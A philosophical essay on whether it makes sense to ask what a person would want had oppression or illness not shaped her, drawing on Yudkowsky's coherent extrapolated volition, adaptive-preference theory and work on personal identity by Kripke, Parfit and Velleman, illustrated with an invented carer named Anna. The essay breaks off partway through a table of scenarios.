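# What people would want had oppression or illness not formed them, and whether the question has an answer

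## The question and the argument behind it

People often want things they would stop wanting if they knew more or thought longer. Philosophers and economists who hold that people should get what they want have therefore tried to consider what people would want in better conditions, rather than what they happen to want. One name for this is *extrapolated volition*, meaning what a person would want if she could correct some of her limits, such as ignorance or haste. The idea is part of the theory of well-being, and since 2004 it has also been part of a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at.

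Ignorance and haste limit a person at the moment of choosing. Racism, patriarchy or a long illness can act much earlier, shaping a child's character and values over many years until the adult wants what she wants partly because of them. A lasting circumstance of this kind is a *formative condition*. It is harder to correct for than a missing fact, which one can simply tell her. Correcting for a formative condition seems to require asking what she would want if it had never been there. The answer would be a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened had something been otherwise. It is not obvious that the question has an answer, or why the answer should matter to the woman who did live through the condition.

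Anna, an invented example used throughout this report, is forty. Her parents raised her to believe that a woman's needs come last, and nobody around her taught her anything different. She has cared for relatives all her life. She also volunteers at a refuge for women who have left violent men, and she is good at it. When asked what she would change about herself, she says she would like to be even more selfless, because she sometimes resents having no evening to herself and is ashamed of that. Nobody is forcing her, she is not misinformed in any obvious way, and she does not complain. Her *self-ideal* is the kind of person she wishes she were. Suppose someone wants to help Anna and thinks this means giving her what she really wants.

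### Fred's diamond and Anna's ideal

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explains extrapolation with the example of Fred, who faces two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that it is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. He argues that a friend who hands over box A has not really helped, because Fred will be disappointed, will wish he had chosen box B, and would have asked for it had he known where the diamond was. People simply say that Fred wants box B because he differs so little from a Fred who knows where the diamond is. Strictly, they have imagined that second Fred and reported his choice.

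Yudkowsky also describes a case where the gap is far wider. Fred is now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and Yudkowsky asks what he would want the code of an AI to look like. Fred would need years of teaching before he could answer. Different possible Freds would reach different answers, and today's Fred might not recognise himself in any of those Freds. Yudkowsky calls this sort of unpredictability *spread*.

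*Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on the wishes on which humanity's extrapolated volitions agree. Two of the four clauses that describe the extrapolation, *knew more* and *thought faster*, cover the diamond and cases like it. Yudkowsky illustrates the second with someone who plans to get a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see a much simpler way after another week's thought. For Anna these clauses probably change little. She might learn that the town will pay for a carer on Thursdays, or work out a better timetable, and she would spend the free hours at the refuge.

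The third clause, *were more the people we wished we were*, brings in a person's own ideal of herself. Yudkowsky's example is again Fred, who has decided to kill a man called Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, and the stated reason is a rationalisation. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified at his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

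Anna's resentment at having no evening to herself corresponds to Fred's hatred, and her hope to want nothing for herself corresponds to his hope to hate nobody. If we extrapolate in the same way, Anna ends up wanting less for herself than she does now. Most readers will be glad that Fred's ideal prevails over his hatred and uneasy that Anna's prevails over her resentment, but nothing in the procedure explains the difference. It comes from the judgment that Fred's ideal does him credit, while somebody wronged Anna by giving her hers.

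The fourth clause, *had grown up farther together*, might help her more. Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate the person one would become alone in a padded cell, and he wants to include the social influences that make people nicer. Ten more years among the women at the refuge could well weaken Anna's conviction. But she is already forty, many of the people around her learned the same lessons, and being nicer is what she is trying to do. The clause adds years to her life but does not change her childhood. Yudkowsky also counts only the desires that a person would want counted in her volition, so Anna would keep the ideal and discard the resentment.

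*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, gives a later version of the proposal. It describes three directions of extrapolation: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more reflectivity, which means self-knowledge and to some degree self-control. It has no clause about the people we wish we were. In one example, a campaigner believes that he wants to outlaw green shoes out of the goodness of his heart. He would change his mind if he saw a printout of his own emotions, including his bitterness towards people who wear green shoes. Anna's printout would show a small girl whose parents praised her for giving up her turn, and no hidden malice. Seeing it, she might reconsider, or she might think that she had been lucky in her parents. Arbital concedes that more self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control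 which, and that question is most of the difficulty in Anna's case.

Yudkowsky thinks a helpful friend should extrapolate someone's wishes only as far as that person would readily agree, since people extrapolate badly and like to meddle in others' lives for the others' own good. By that rule, a friend should leave Anna's ideal alone. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a powerful AI. But whoever does the extrapolating, the four clauses seem to start too late for Anna, after her upbringing has shaped her. A natural repair is to take away the upbringing first and then ask what she wants.

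### Adaptive preferences

Writers on justice came to a similar thought by noticing that people who have very little often want very little. They called such wishes *adaptive preferences*, meaning preferences that a person forms in response to limited options. In the cases at issue here, injustice limits the options. The term goes back to the social theorist Jon Elster, whose example in *Sour Grapes* (1983) is the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster uses the fable to challenge utilitarians, who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. On their view, the fox loses nothing by going without grapes he thinks are sour. But he thinks they are sour because he is convinced that he cannot have them, so his preference is a poor justification for his going without.

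Unlike Elster's fox, which once wanted the grapes, Anna never wanted what she lacks. The economist Amartya Sen, whose work the philosopher Martha Nussbaum discusses in *Women and Human Development* (2000), widened the idea to people who have gone without something for so long that they never came to want it. Nussbaum's own examples are from India. Vasanti stayed for years in a violent marriage. She thought the violence was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, and she had no idea that it violated her rights. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework. She did not protest, because she thought this was just how things were.

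Vasanti later left her husband, and she now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Nussbaum reads Vasanti's adaptation as shallower than Jayamma's, since Vasanti had always wanted the violence to end. Jayamma first had to see her situation as bad, and then to see herself as a citizen with a right to a better one.

Harriet Baber rejects this reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* (2009). She thinks both women were making the best of a bad situation. On her view, Jayamma would have taken a raise if anyone had offered one, and Vasanti did not want the violence but preferred a home and basic necessities with it to going without them. If Baber is right, the problem is these women's options, not their wishes, and we can find out what Vasanti wants without imagining a different Vasanti. Baber treats this as an empirical question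 to be settled case by case, which seems sensible. But her reading does not fit Anna, who would give away a free evening if she had one. The problem in Anna's case seems to be what she hopes to become, and better options would not change that.

In *Oppression By Choice* (1994), the philosopher Ann Cudd asked why oppressed people sometimes appear to join in and reinforce their own oppression. Charlotte Knowles, in *Beyond adaptive preferences* (2021), quotes a later book by Cudd, from 2006, which says that the desires of the oppressed turn away from "goods and even needs that, absent those conditions, they would want". The last clause is a counterfactual, and the idea of adaptive preferences takes it for granted. It presupposes that there is something these people would want in the absence of oppression, and that it differs from what they want now.

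Knowles finds the same assumption across most of the literature and calls it the natural trajectory claim: without impositions such as deprivation or oppressive norms, people would move towards a flourishing life. She doubts that it holds generally, citing a group of educated, well-off women who took up pole dancing and defended lad magazines when other careers were open to them and nobody would have penalised them for staying at home. This evidence is limited, as Knowles partly grants, because these women also grew up under patriarchy, so their choices do not show what anyone would choose without it. For the same reason, nobody can confirm the claim by pointing to a woman raised entirely outside patriarchy.

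John Stuart Mill had already argued in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that what people call the nature of women is "an eminently artificial thing", the product of repression in some directions and forced growth in others. He compares it to a tree whose owners keep one half in a vapour bath and the other half in the snow, and then suppose it grew that way by itself. Part of women's training was being told, much as Anna's parents told her, that their nature is to live for others and to have no life except in their affections.

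Mill concluded that nobody knew what women were like by nature, and that nobody could know it as long as people had seen the sexes only in their present relation. The only possible evidence was what remained after subtracting every trait that education or circumstances might explain, and no one understood the formation of character well enough to do the subtraction. Women could not find out by introspection, since most of their capabilities had never been used and were unknown even to them. Mill could therefore only conjecture, and he thought it probable that few women capable of anything else would choose marriage on its existing terms if other honourable ways of life were open to them.

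Mill says that nobody knows the answer, which is compatible with there being one. He also thought that nobody needed it for practical purposes, since women who were free to try things would not do what did not suit them.

### The argument in five premises

Someone who wants to help Anna now, at forty, may feel unable to wait for Mill's experiment. The argument for consulting the woman Anna would have been is as follows.

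1. Wishes that come from injustice or illness are unsafe guides to what would be good for a person and to what others should do for her.
2. There is a version of the person without the formative condition, and that version is still her.
3. Of all the ways in which the condition might have been absent, one is the right one to consult.
4. There is a fact about what she wants there.
5. That wish has a claim on the actual person, so that she and anyone acting for her have a reason to go by it.

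In this report, a *scenario* is one fully described way the formative condition might have been absent, and a *counterfactual self* is the person as she would have been in a given scenario.

None of the writers above defends all five premises. Cudd's phrase seems to depend on something like premises 2 to 4, because it would refer to nothing if there were nothing the oppressed would have wanted. Yudkowsky needs something like premise 5 for his corrected Freds, though not for a Fred with a different childhood. The argument depends on every premise. If the woman with the other upbringing is somebody else, Anna has no more reason to obey her than to obey a stranger. There may be many such women, one with different parents, another with the same parents in a fairer country, and they may want different things. Even a single scenario, however carefully described, may leave her wishes open. Even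 if none of these problems arose, Anna could still ask why a woman who has never nursed anyone should tell her how to live.

The remaining sections test the premises in turn. Premise 1 comes first because without it there is no reason to look for a replacement for Anna's own wishes.

### Are such wishes unsafe guides?

The best case for premise 1 is that a wish is not evidence of what is good for someone if her upbringing would have produced it either way. If two girls, one who would thrive on a life of service and one who would be miserable in it, are both brought up as Anna was, they will have the same ideal at forty. The ideal therefore can't be used to tell them apart. Anna may be the one who would thrive, but her wish is no evidence of it.

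Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine. It covered many widows and widowers. Of the widowers, 45.6% described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of the widows, although Indian widows tended to be particularly deprived in health and nutrition. If the authorities had relied on these answers, they would have sent the doctors to the men. But a survey records only what people tell the surveyor. Some widows may have known they were ill and thought it unseemly to mention it; Nussbaum notes that oppressed women often tell people they trust something very different from what they say in front of others. The figures establish that the widows' answers were an unsafe guide, but not that the widows were content.

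Nussbaum also describes women in a village in Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they petitioned for water and electricity, and they would not have chosen to go back. In this case, at least, their earlier contentment clearly ended once they knew something better. The programme also shaped these women, and a sceptic could say it replaced one set of trained responses with another. But clean water prevents disease whatever people have been taught to think of it.

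The first objection is that upbringing shapes every preference, so if that made a wish untrustworthy, no wish could be trusted. Anna's parents taught her that her needs come last, but daughters who are taught that their needs count as much as anyone's did not choose that lesson either. Nussbaum raises a version of this objection against the philosopher Richard Brandt, who proposed in 1979 to find people's rational desires through a "cognitive psychotherapy" that repeatedly confronts them with facts and avoids all talk of values. Brandt hoped it would remove prejudices such as the aversion to marrying someone of another race, which no child would feel without cultural training. Nussbaum objects that a method that removes everything culture taught removes too much, because a child without cultural training might also lack a horror of cruelty and a passion for justice.

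The fact that a preference is adaptive does not distinguish the bad cases from the good ones either. Most people who wanted to fly like birds as children gave up the wish when they found that they could not, and were probably better off for it. Nussbaum's wish to be the best opera singer in the world is a similar case. Dale Dorsey, in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), goes further and argues that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive. He leaves open whether they are problematic at all.

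The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is that nearly all desires form in some social setting, but deformed desires form in response to unjust conditions. This distinguishes Anna from the daughter of the other parents, though it requires a theory of justice to identify which influences were unjust. Nussbaum welcomes this requirement; she thinks Elster already needed such a theory to distinguish the acquiescent serf from the short man who gives up on basketball. But someone who already has a theory of what people are entitled to could apply it directly to Anna's situation, without needing to ask what Anna would have wanted under other conditions.

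The reply also casts doubt on too much. Vasanti's work for other battered women seems to have grown out of the injustice in her own marriage, yet few people would call it an unsafe guide. Anna's work at the refuge may owe something to the same upbringing as her wish to have no needs. Feminists themselves disagree about traits like hers. Some want to honour care as a moral motive that philosophers neglected because they associated it with women, while Jean Hampton warned that a woman who always puts others first is easy to exploit. And the reply doesn't cover illness. A boy who falls into a deep depression at thirteen, and at thirty wants only to be left alone, may not have suffered any injustice.

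Premise 1 is better stated this way: the condition that produced the wish also damaged the person's means of checking it. This covers both Anna and the depressed man. Upbringing gives everyone wishes that may not suit them, and most people find this out by trying the thing and noticing that they are unhappy. Anna cannot easily do that because she has learned from her ideal to treat her unhappiness as a failing, so when she resents a lost evening, she concludes that she must try harder. The depressed man has lost much of the capacity for enjoyment that might have shown him that company suits him. This version of the premise still needs a value judgment about what counts as a sign that a life is going badly, but a more modest one than a full theory of justice. Other parents' daughters can generally check their wishes, and so can Vasanti, who remembers the marriage and knows what she is helping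 other women to leave.

Even restated this way, the premise implies only that Anna's wish needs an outside check, not that the wish is wrong for her. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018), Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from the standpoint of her earlier life and good for her later, after experience has changed what is worth having for her. On this view, it would have been better for Anna at five to have different parents, but at forty it may be better for her to keep caring for people than to start the life a different childhood would have prepared her for.

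## Whether she would still be the same person

Anna's wish to be more selfless needs an outside check, and the natural one is the woman she would have been with a different upbringing. According to Premise 2, there is such a woman and she is still Anna. "Still Anna" can mean two things. *Numerical identity* is being the same individual, however much changed. The baby in an old photograph and the forty-year-old woman who keeps the photograph are numerically identical, though they have almost nothing in common. *Practical identity* consists of the values, roles and attachments by which a person understands who she is, and people can survive losing a good deal of it. Numerical identity is easier to settle, and in cases like Anna's it depends mostly on dates.

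### Conditions older than the person

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that a person could not have had different origins. *On Being Different* (2009), a short paper on sex and counterfactuals, retells his example of Elizabeth II. Kripke thinks that if Mr and Mrs Truman had a daughter whose life was as much like the Queen's as possible, she would not be Elizabeth, even in a world where Elizabeth's actual parents had no daughter, because Elizabeth had to come from the same egg and sperm. Derek Parfit added in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that if your parents had conceived a child a month earlier or later than they conceived you, that child would have been somebody else, because it would have come from different cells.

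These two claims lead to a result about formative conditions.

1. Anna could not have existed without the particular egg and sperm from which she grew.
2. Those two cells met only because her parents conceived a child in one particular month, and probably at one particular hour.
3. An old and widespread injustice affects whom people marry, where they live and when they have children. Without it there would have been different couples and different dates, and the differences multiply with each generation.
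4. So in a history without the injustice the two cells almost certainly never meet, and Anna never exists.
5. An injustice that first reached her after birth had no influence on that meeting. Without it, the same baby goes on to have a different life.

Step 5 does not depend on Kripke, because anyone who thinks Anna could have eaten something else yesterday already accepts that an existing individual could have gone on differently. Step 4 does depend on him, and it also requires the injustice to be large. The philosopher David Velleman points out in *Persons in Prospect* that a stockpile of nuclear weapons may change only a few thousand lives until someone fires them, and that until then most couples have the same children at the same times as they would have without it. A wrong confined to one distant village might likewise leave Anna's conception as it was.

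Slavery was not confined in that way. Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, takes it that the Atlantic slave trade changed the world so much that nobody now alive would exist without it. On this view, asking what a Black American woman born in 1985 would want had there been no slavery means asking about a history in which neither she nor her white classmates exist. But her teachers expected little of her, a lender turned her parents away and an employer threw out her application, all after she was born. She would still exist in a history without these wrongs, so one can at least ask what she would want there. Her parents in that history would still remember segregation, though, and would presumably still warn her about the police.

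The same distinction applies to patriarchy. Suppose Anna's mother left school at sixteen because her family saw no point in educating a girl, and married a man she met at the shop where she worked. If patriarchy had never existed, she would probably have stayed at school, and Anna would not have been born. We can imagine Anna herself without patriarchy only if it stops affecting her after she is conceived. But patriarchy would still have formed her parents, so it may be hard to see why they would raise her differently.

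With illness, it matters whether the person inherited it. The boy whose depression began at thirteen had already existed for thirteen years. He may have been born susceptible to depression, but a scenario can remove the illness and leave the susceptibility. Cystic fibrosis is different, because a child inherits a faulty copy of the same gene from each parent and so has the disease from conception. If her parents had avoided it by choosing another embryo, they would have had another child. If a doctor had repaired the gene in the fertilised egg, it seems right to say that the same child would have grown up healthy. Appiah (1990), in *But Would That Still Be Me?*, mentions a stricter view, on which a person's essence is the chromosomal structure her parents produced. Read literally, that view would make the repaired child somebody else, which seems too much to conclude from a change to one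 gene. Kripke's own condition concerns which cells a person came from, and it does not obviously require those cells to stay the same in every detail.

### Harm, and having someone to ask

Parfit used these facts about conception to raise what he called the nonidentity problem. If people waste resources now, those who live in the twenty-second century will be poorer. But thrift would have changed who had children together and when, so those particular people would not have existed. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the waste made them worse off. Parfit asks whether anyone has been harmed, whereas Premise 2 concerns whether there is anyone whose wishes could be consulted.

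The two questions can have different answers. Herstein (2009), in *Historic Injustice, Group Membership and Harm to Individuals*, notes that on one version of Parfit's argument, a person whose life is not worth living can count as harmed by a wrong that led to her birth, because not existing would have been better for her. That gives her a complaint, but she does not exist in the history without the wrong, so she has no wishes there. Whether she is glad to be alive therefore makes no difference to premise 2.

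Philosophers have studied the question about harm in the dispute over compensation for historic wrongs, and some of their answers might be thought to show that the question about wishes has an answer too. Michael Levin's *Reverse discrimination, shackled runners, and personal identity* (1980) brought personal identity into the debate about reverse discrimination, the practice of favouring members of groups that have suffered discrimination. The image of a shackled runner suggests someone who would still exist if the shackles were removed, so it does not fit an injustice older than the runner. In 1984 Christopher Morris applied Parfit's problem to the rectification of past wrongs. Lambrecht credits him with raising it there first, although Levin's paper is four years older. Herstein cites Morris for the point that the effects of an event spread over time and so determine the identity of more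 and more people.

Others have drawn the conclusion bluntly. Herstein quotes a 2004 book by Stephen Kershnar for the claim that "the descendants of slaves were not harmed by slavery", and *The Inheritance-Based Claim to Reparations* gives the same reason, that they owe slavery their existence. *Why the Comparative Utility Argument is a Red Herring* points out that it would be much bolder to claim that slavery helped the descendants.

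Bernard Boxill and George Sher answer that there were later wrongs too. Cohen (2009) tries to complete their argument in *Compensation for Historic Injustices*, and summarises it as the claim that wrongdoers owe their victims reparation and that failing to pay it is a further wrong. Suppose a woman gains her freedom in 1865 and her former owner owes her compensation. Her daughter is born in 1870, and a week later the owner still has not paid. The daughter's existence cannot depend on his failure to pay that week, because she has already been born. She grows up poorer than she would have if he had paid then. So he now owes her something as well, and if nobody pays her, her own son can also be wronged once he is born. Lambrecht, who defends the identity objection against several replies, allows that such a chain of wrongs may lead from the past to people alive now.

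This reply also applies to wishes, because each link in the chain begins after a birth, so the person whose wishes are in question still exists. One can ask what the daughter would have wanted had the money come when she was a week old. But that scenario removes only the unpaid debt. Her mother was still a slave, and the girl still hears about it. For a person alive today, one can remove at most the wrongs people have done to her since her conception, and her counterfactual self still has the same ancestors with the same history.

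The other replies do not apply to this question. Some philosophers define harm without comparing the victim's life with any alternative. Elizabeth Harman counts an action as harmful if it causes pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even to someone who would not otherwise have existed. Lambrecht objects that this covers too little, since a stolen bicycle calls for redress and need not cause any of these. He prefers to base redress on the wrong itself. A man who sleeps in your bed while you are away wrongs you even if you never find out and are no worse off. Even if these accounts succeed, they explain how a person can have a complaint in the world as it is, and none of them shows that she would exist in a world without the injustice.

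Herstein's own solution comes closer, because it relies on the identity of a group rather than of an individual. He argues that some people's attachment to a group is part of who they are, so a lasting harm to the group also harms them, and that the group persists through the generations as its members change. The Māori existed before the colonisation of New Zealand, so perhaps one can ask what they would want as a people if it had not happened, even though no Māori person now alive would exist. African Americans are a harder case, since slavery helped to create the group. Even when a group predates the injustice, the answer would be about the group, so a living member would learn only what strangers with her ancestors' customs would want.

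### If I had been a man

The scenarios so far have changed what happened to a woman but not her sex. But people often compare themselves with the other sex, and Anna might well wonder what she would want if she had been her own brother. *On Being Different* discusses a case adapted from a recollection by the philosopher Sally Haslanger. A professor gives each man in a logic seminar a topic in contemporary logic and gives the only woman a historical figure, because he assumes she will write about history. She says, "If I had been a man, I wouldn't have been treated this way."

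Her claim seems plainly true, but it is a problem for anyone who agrees with Kripke that her origin is essential to her. If it is, so is the genetic material she got from it, and if that material determines her sex, she could not have been male. On the usual analysis, which is David Lewis's, a counterfactual is about the possible situations most like the actual one in which its first clause holds. Here there would be none, and Lewis counts a counterfactual with no such situations as true by default. That makes her claim true, but it also makes it true that if she had been a man she would have been treated in exactly this way. If Anna asked what she would want as a man, every answer would be true.

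*On Being Different* ends by tentatively preferring to give up Kripke's claim. Another option is to deny that genes determine sex. Natalie Stoljar argues that they do not, because the development of the foetus also plays a part. Appiah mentions people with XY chromosomes who never developed male genitals, and says he would find it odd to call them really male. These cases show that some individuals could have had the other sex with the same genes, but they hardly capture what the student meant, since she was not suggesting that her hormones might have failed to work.

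Lewis himself thought that each of us has *counterparts* in other possible situations, people who are not numerically identical with us but resemble us closely enough in the respects that matter. He seems to have allowed them different origins from ours, so the woman born in 1985 might have a counterpart in a world without slavery. That would rescue premise 2. But the counterpart would count as her only because of some resemblance, and somebody would have to choose which respects matter. If those respects include her values, the counterpart has the same wishes and cannot serve as a check on them. If they do not, it is unclear why a resemblance in, say, build and temperament makes the counterpart's wishes hers.

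The simplest way to avoid the problem is to read "man" as a social position. The student would then be saying that she would have got a logic topic if she had kept the same body but held the position men occupy in that seminar. *On Being Different* considers this reading and rejects it because ordinary speakers do not separate sex from gender so neatly. Even if that is right, someone trying to find out what Anna would want need not care what most people mean by the sentence. She can ask what Anna would want if her parents had raised her as they raised her brother, and nothing Kripke says rules that out.

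### Social position and the social individual

Haslanger's own definitions, from a 2000 paper, make gender and race entirely a matter of social position. On her account, a woman is someone whom others systematically subordinate, economically, politically, legally or socially, and mark out for this treatment by real or imagined bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction. A man is someone whom others mark out in a corresponding way for privilege. A group is racialised if others subordinate or privilege its members and mark them out by features that they take as evidence of ancestry in a certain part of the world. Haslanger also thinks gender depends on context, so one person may be in the position of a woman in some situations and not in others.

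On this definition, a society without sexism has females but no women, and a society without racism has no races. This supports premise 2, though it may seem to threaten it, because a person can leave a position, as someone can stop being a tenant. If being a woman is a position, Anna could be outside it in another scenario and still be Anna. The definition leaves open what she would care about then.

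In *The Metaphysics of Gender* (2011), Charlotte Witt distinguishes the human organism; the person, who is capable of a first-person perspective; and the social individual, who occupies social positions such as parent, doctor or citizen. She thinks something must organise a social individual's many roles into one, just as bricks and timber must be organised for shelter to become a house. In societies like ours, she thinks gender does this, because people judge how a woman behaves as a doctor or a daughter partly by what they expect of women. She concludes that gender is essential to the social individual, who could not have had the other gender, or none, though the organism could.

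Anna's life fits this description well. She is a daughter, a carer and a volunteer, and in each role she tries to meet one standard of how a woman should behave. If Witt is right, the Anna whose parents raised her like her brother is the same organism but a different social individual. A scenario that removed only the injustice attached to being a woman, and in which gender still organised people's roles, might keep the same social individual, since Witt does not make subordination part of what a woman is. But Witt's claim is about what holds a social individual together. One can accept it and still wonder why Anna should identify with the social individual and not with the organism or the person, and answering that requires knowing what matters to her.

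In his paper on this question, Appiah asks whether he might have been born a girl. He concedes for the sake of argument that he could not, because a girl born to his parents would have come from a different egg and sperm. He then asks whether he might have been *raised* as a girl without any genetic change, as has happened to boys after a botched circumcision, and thinks that he would then have been the same individual. But he thinks "would that still be me?" can also be a question about what he calls ethical identity, which is close to practical identity as defined above. He is inclined to say that a sex change would leave him the same metaphysical person but make him a different ethical person. A transsexual person might say the opposite, that this would be "the real me". Appiah does not think that people choose their answers. The right one depends on how central being a man actually is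 to someone's identity.

Appiah's paper treats race differently. If surgeons could remove every visible sign of an African American woman's descent, Appiah thinks almost everyone in our society who considered the case would say she was still herself, whether or not the change was a good idea. His only evidence is his sense of what people would say. He thinks this is because racial identity depends on descent, which surgery cannot change, and more exactly on what people suppose goes with descent, which is living as a member of a group that its members and others recognise as a community.

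That explanation suggests a different answer here. The surgeon changes the woman's looks but not her memories of living in that community. If nobody had ever treated her as black, she would look the same but lack those memories. If the life is what matters, the woman who never lived it may well be a different ethical person, even though the surgeon's patient is not. Appiah expects that in a truly nonsexist and nonracist society, gender would at least look radically different and race might wither away as an identity. He thinks ethnic identities would probably survive, and that being African American could become one. So some of what people now regard as central to themselves would be missing if nobody oppressed them.

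Anna would presumably say that a woman who wanted her evenings to herself would not be her. It would be wrong to let that answer settle the matter, as the practical identity test seems to, because her conviction that selflessness is central to who she is came from the same upbringing as her wish to be more selfless. She would be rejecting a check on her upbringing's influence because of a conviction that her upbringing gave her. The case of the man with depression shows how much the test depends on luck. If he thinks of his illness as something that happened to him, he will accept the healthy man as himself. If he fell ill too young to remember much else, he may say just as sincerely that this is who he is. It would be strange if he had a counterfactual self worth consulting in one case and not in the other.

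Numerical identity avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on how a person sees herself. But it requires so little similarity that Anna would have been numerically the same person even if her upbringing had been completely different.

### Two lives that share an infancy

Parfit thought that *psychological connectedness* and *continuity*, rather than numerical identity, are what matter in survival. A person is connected with someone in the future if that person will remember her experiences, carry out her intentions, or keep her beliefs, desires and other traits. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of such connections, so Anna at forty may be continuous with Anna at four even if she remembers nothing from that age. Parfit later gave more weight to connections that involve what is distinctive of a person or what she values in herself. His view bears directly on premise 2. According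 to Velleman, Parfit thought that even if the same egg and sperm would always produce the same person, different circumstances could produce adults who were not related in the way that makes sameness matter.

In Parfit's best-known case, a machine scans his body and builds an exact copy on Mars, but it damages his heart, and he will die within days. The copy loves Parfit's wife, will look after his children and can finish his book. Parfit argues that having this copy is about as good as surviving. He then imagines that the machine made the copy forty years ago and the copy has lived its own life since. He says that having such a copy is better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as ordinary survival.

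Anna and the woman with the other upbringing are much less closely connected than Parfit and his forty-year-old copy, who had the same character, memories, opinions and plans on the day they separated. The two Annas separated in infancy. Most adults remember nothing from their first two or three years, and an infant has no projects to pass on. The women may still have the same quick temper or a similar ear for music. Each is psychologically continuous with the infant through forty years of overlapping connections, but that does not make them continuous with each other. A chain from Anna to the other woman would have to go back to the infant and then forward again, and Parfit does not allow a chain to run in both directions. If psychological connection is what matters, numerical identity gives Anna hardly any reason to regard the other woman's wishes as her own.

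The man with depression has a stronger claim to be the same person, because his actual and counterfactual lives separate only at thirteen. Without the illness, he would at thirty remember the same house and the same friends, and he might still have the ambitions he had as a boy. When a condition sets in late, the counterfactual self can keep much of the actual person. Racism and patriarchy usually start shaping people early, so less of the person may remain.

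Velleman thinks that even Parfit's fresh copy is not related to Parfit in the right way. He thinks what matters is the causal link that lets a person's thoughts reach a later self. If I look forward to taking my grandchildren to the Empire State Building, the man who takes them will remember looking forward to it and will feel that the outing fulfils that hope. No thought of mine can reach a copy, or a man I might have been. Velleman sometimes wonders what would have become of him if he had not gone back to graduate school in 1978. He accepts that the freelance writer he might have been is David Velleman, but says that this is "so to speak, nothing to me", and he calls such a man his *identical*, not one of his selves.

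Velleman accepts that people can complain about some lost opportunities. If a thief empties his bank account, the thief has harmed his past self, who had a comfortable future to look forward to and lost it. But nobody has an earlier self who looked forward to being born into different circumstances, so in his view the circumstances of a person's birth cannot make her better or worse off. Anna's upbringing began just after birth. At five she might already have hoped for things that her parents taught her to give up, and Velleman could say that they wronged that girl. But at a week old she had no hopes that a later self could remember. So when a condition surrounds a child from the start, his account leaves almost no earlier self who had both a life with it and a life without it ahead of her.

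But Velleman's requirement would rule out too much if it were a rule about whose wishes may count. Yudkowsky's Fred would ask for the other box if he knew where the diamond was. For now, the knowing Fred is only an identical of the actual Fred, since no thought can pass between them, but hardly anyone would say that Fred should therefore ignore what the knowing Fred wants. One reason is that the two differ in little besides one belief. Parfit stressed this kind of resemblance, though Velleman thought it relatively unimportant. Another reason is that somebody can tell Fred where the diamond is. He then becomes a man who knows, and he remembers wanting the diamond before he knew. Anna can learn a great deal about her upbringing and may come to regret it, but she cannot become a woman who never had it.

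## Which counterfactual to run

Even so, a helper could try to work out what Anna would want if she had never had her upbringing. The helper first has to say what "never had her upbringing" means. Premise 3 is that, of all the ways her upbringing could have been absent, one is the right one to consult.

People who talk about undoing an upbringing may mean either of two things. *Editing* means changing something in Anna's mind at forty and letting it develop from there. *Rerunning* means changing something at some date in her childhood and letting the years since then happen again.

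### Editing and rerunning

CEV, as Yudkowsky described it in 2004, extrapolates by making changes to the person as he is now. Yudkowsky says it has to climb "from the foothills of your current self", and that it approximates what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into your mind, had you think for a year, and looked at your opinions after you had grown up for another fifty. In the example of Fred, who plans to kill Steve, the AI might begin with a complete readout of Fred's brain-state. It examines the history of Fred's mind before reducing his hatred, but only to find out where the plan came from. It does not work out what Fred would have been like if he had never met Steve.

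His remarks about infants suggest a reason not to start much further back. He worries that an AI might extrapolate an infant's own volition and produce something that never becomes an ordinary human adult, because nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at adulthood. He raises this as a problem for giving each individual a separate volition, but it also applies to reruns. A helper who starts again from Anna's infancy cannot work out the woman of forty from the infant alone. The helper has to supply parents, a school and a town, and these will largely determine which woman results.

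CEV can still need premise 3, though, because some of people's wishes are about their past. Suppose that after ten more years at the refuge Anna does come to regret how she was brought up. She might say, "I wish I could refuse people without feeling ashamed." That describes a trait, so an AI could lessen the shame and see what she wanted then. But she might instead say, "I wish they had never made me like this." She would then be wishing to be whoever she would have been if her parents had acted differently, without saying what that person is like. To find out, the AI would have to rerun her childhood.

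The clause *extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* lets a person say which of her desires count, and it can have the same result. Anna might say that the desires she owes to her parents' teaching shouldn't count. The AI would then have to know which desires she would have had without that teaching, and Mill thought nobody could work that out.

Many people who say such things probably don't mean them literally, and would be satisfied if the shame went away. But some do, and the AI would then need to know which childhood to substitute for the actual one.

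### Five scenarios

Anyone who reruns a life has to decide what to remove, from what date, and whether to remove it from the person alone, her household, her society or all of history. They also have to decide what replaces it, since a child who does not learn one view of her own needs will learn another, and what to leave as it was. The table shows five ways of making these choices for Anna, starting with an edit for comparison.

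| Scenario | What goes, and when | From whom | What replaces it | What stays | Does Anna exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The belief that her needs come last, now | Anna | Another view of her needs, or none | Her memories, habits, relatives and work | Yes |
| B | Her parents' teaching of that belief, from age five | One household | Whatever they tell her instead | Her parents, the town, the school, her first five years | Yes |
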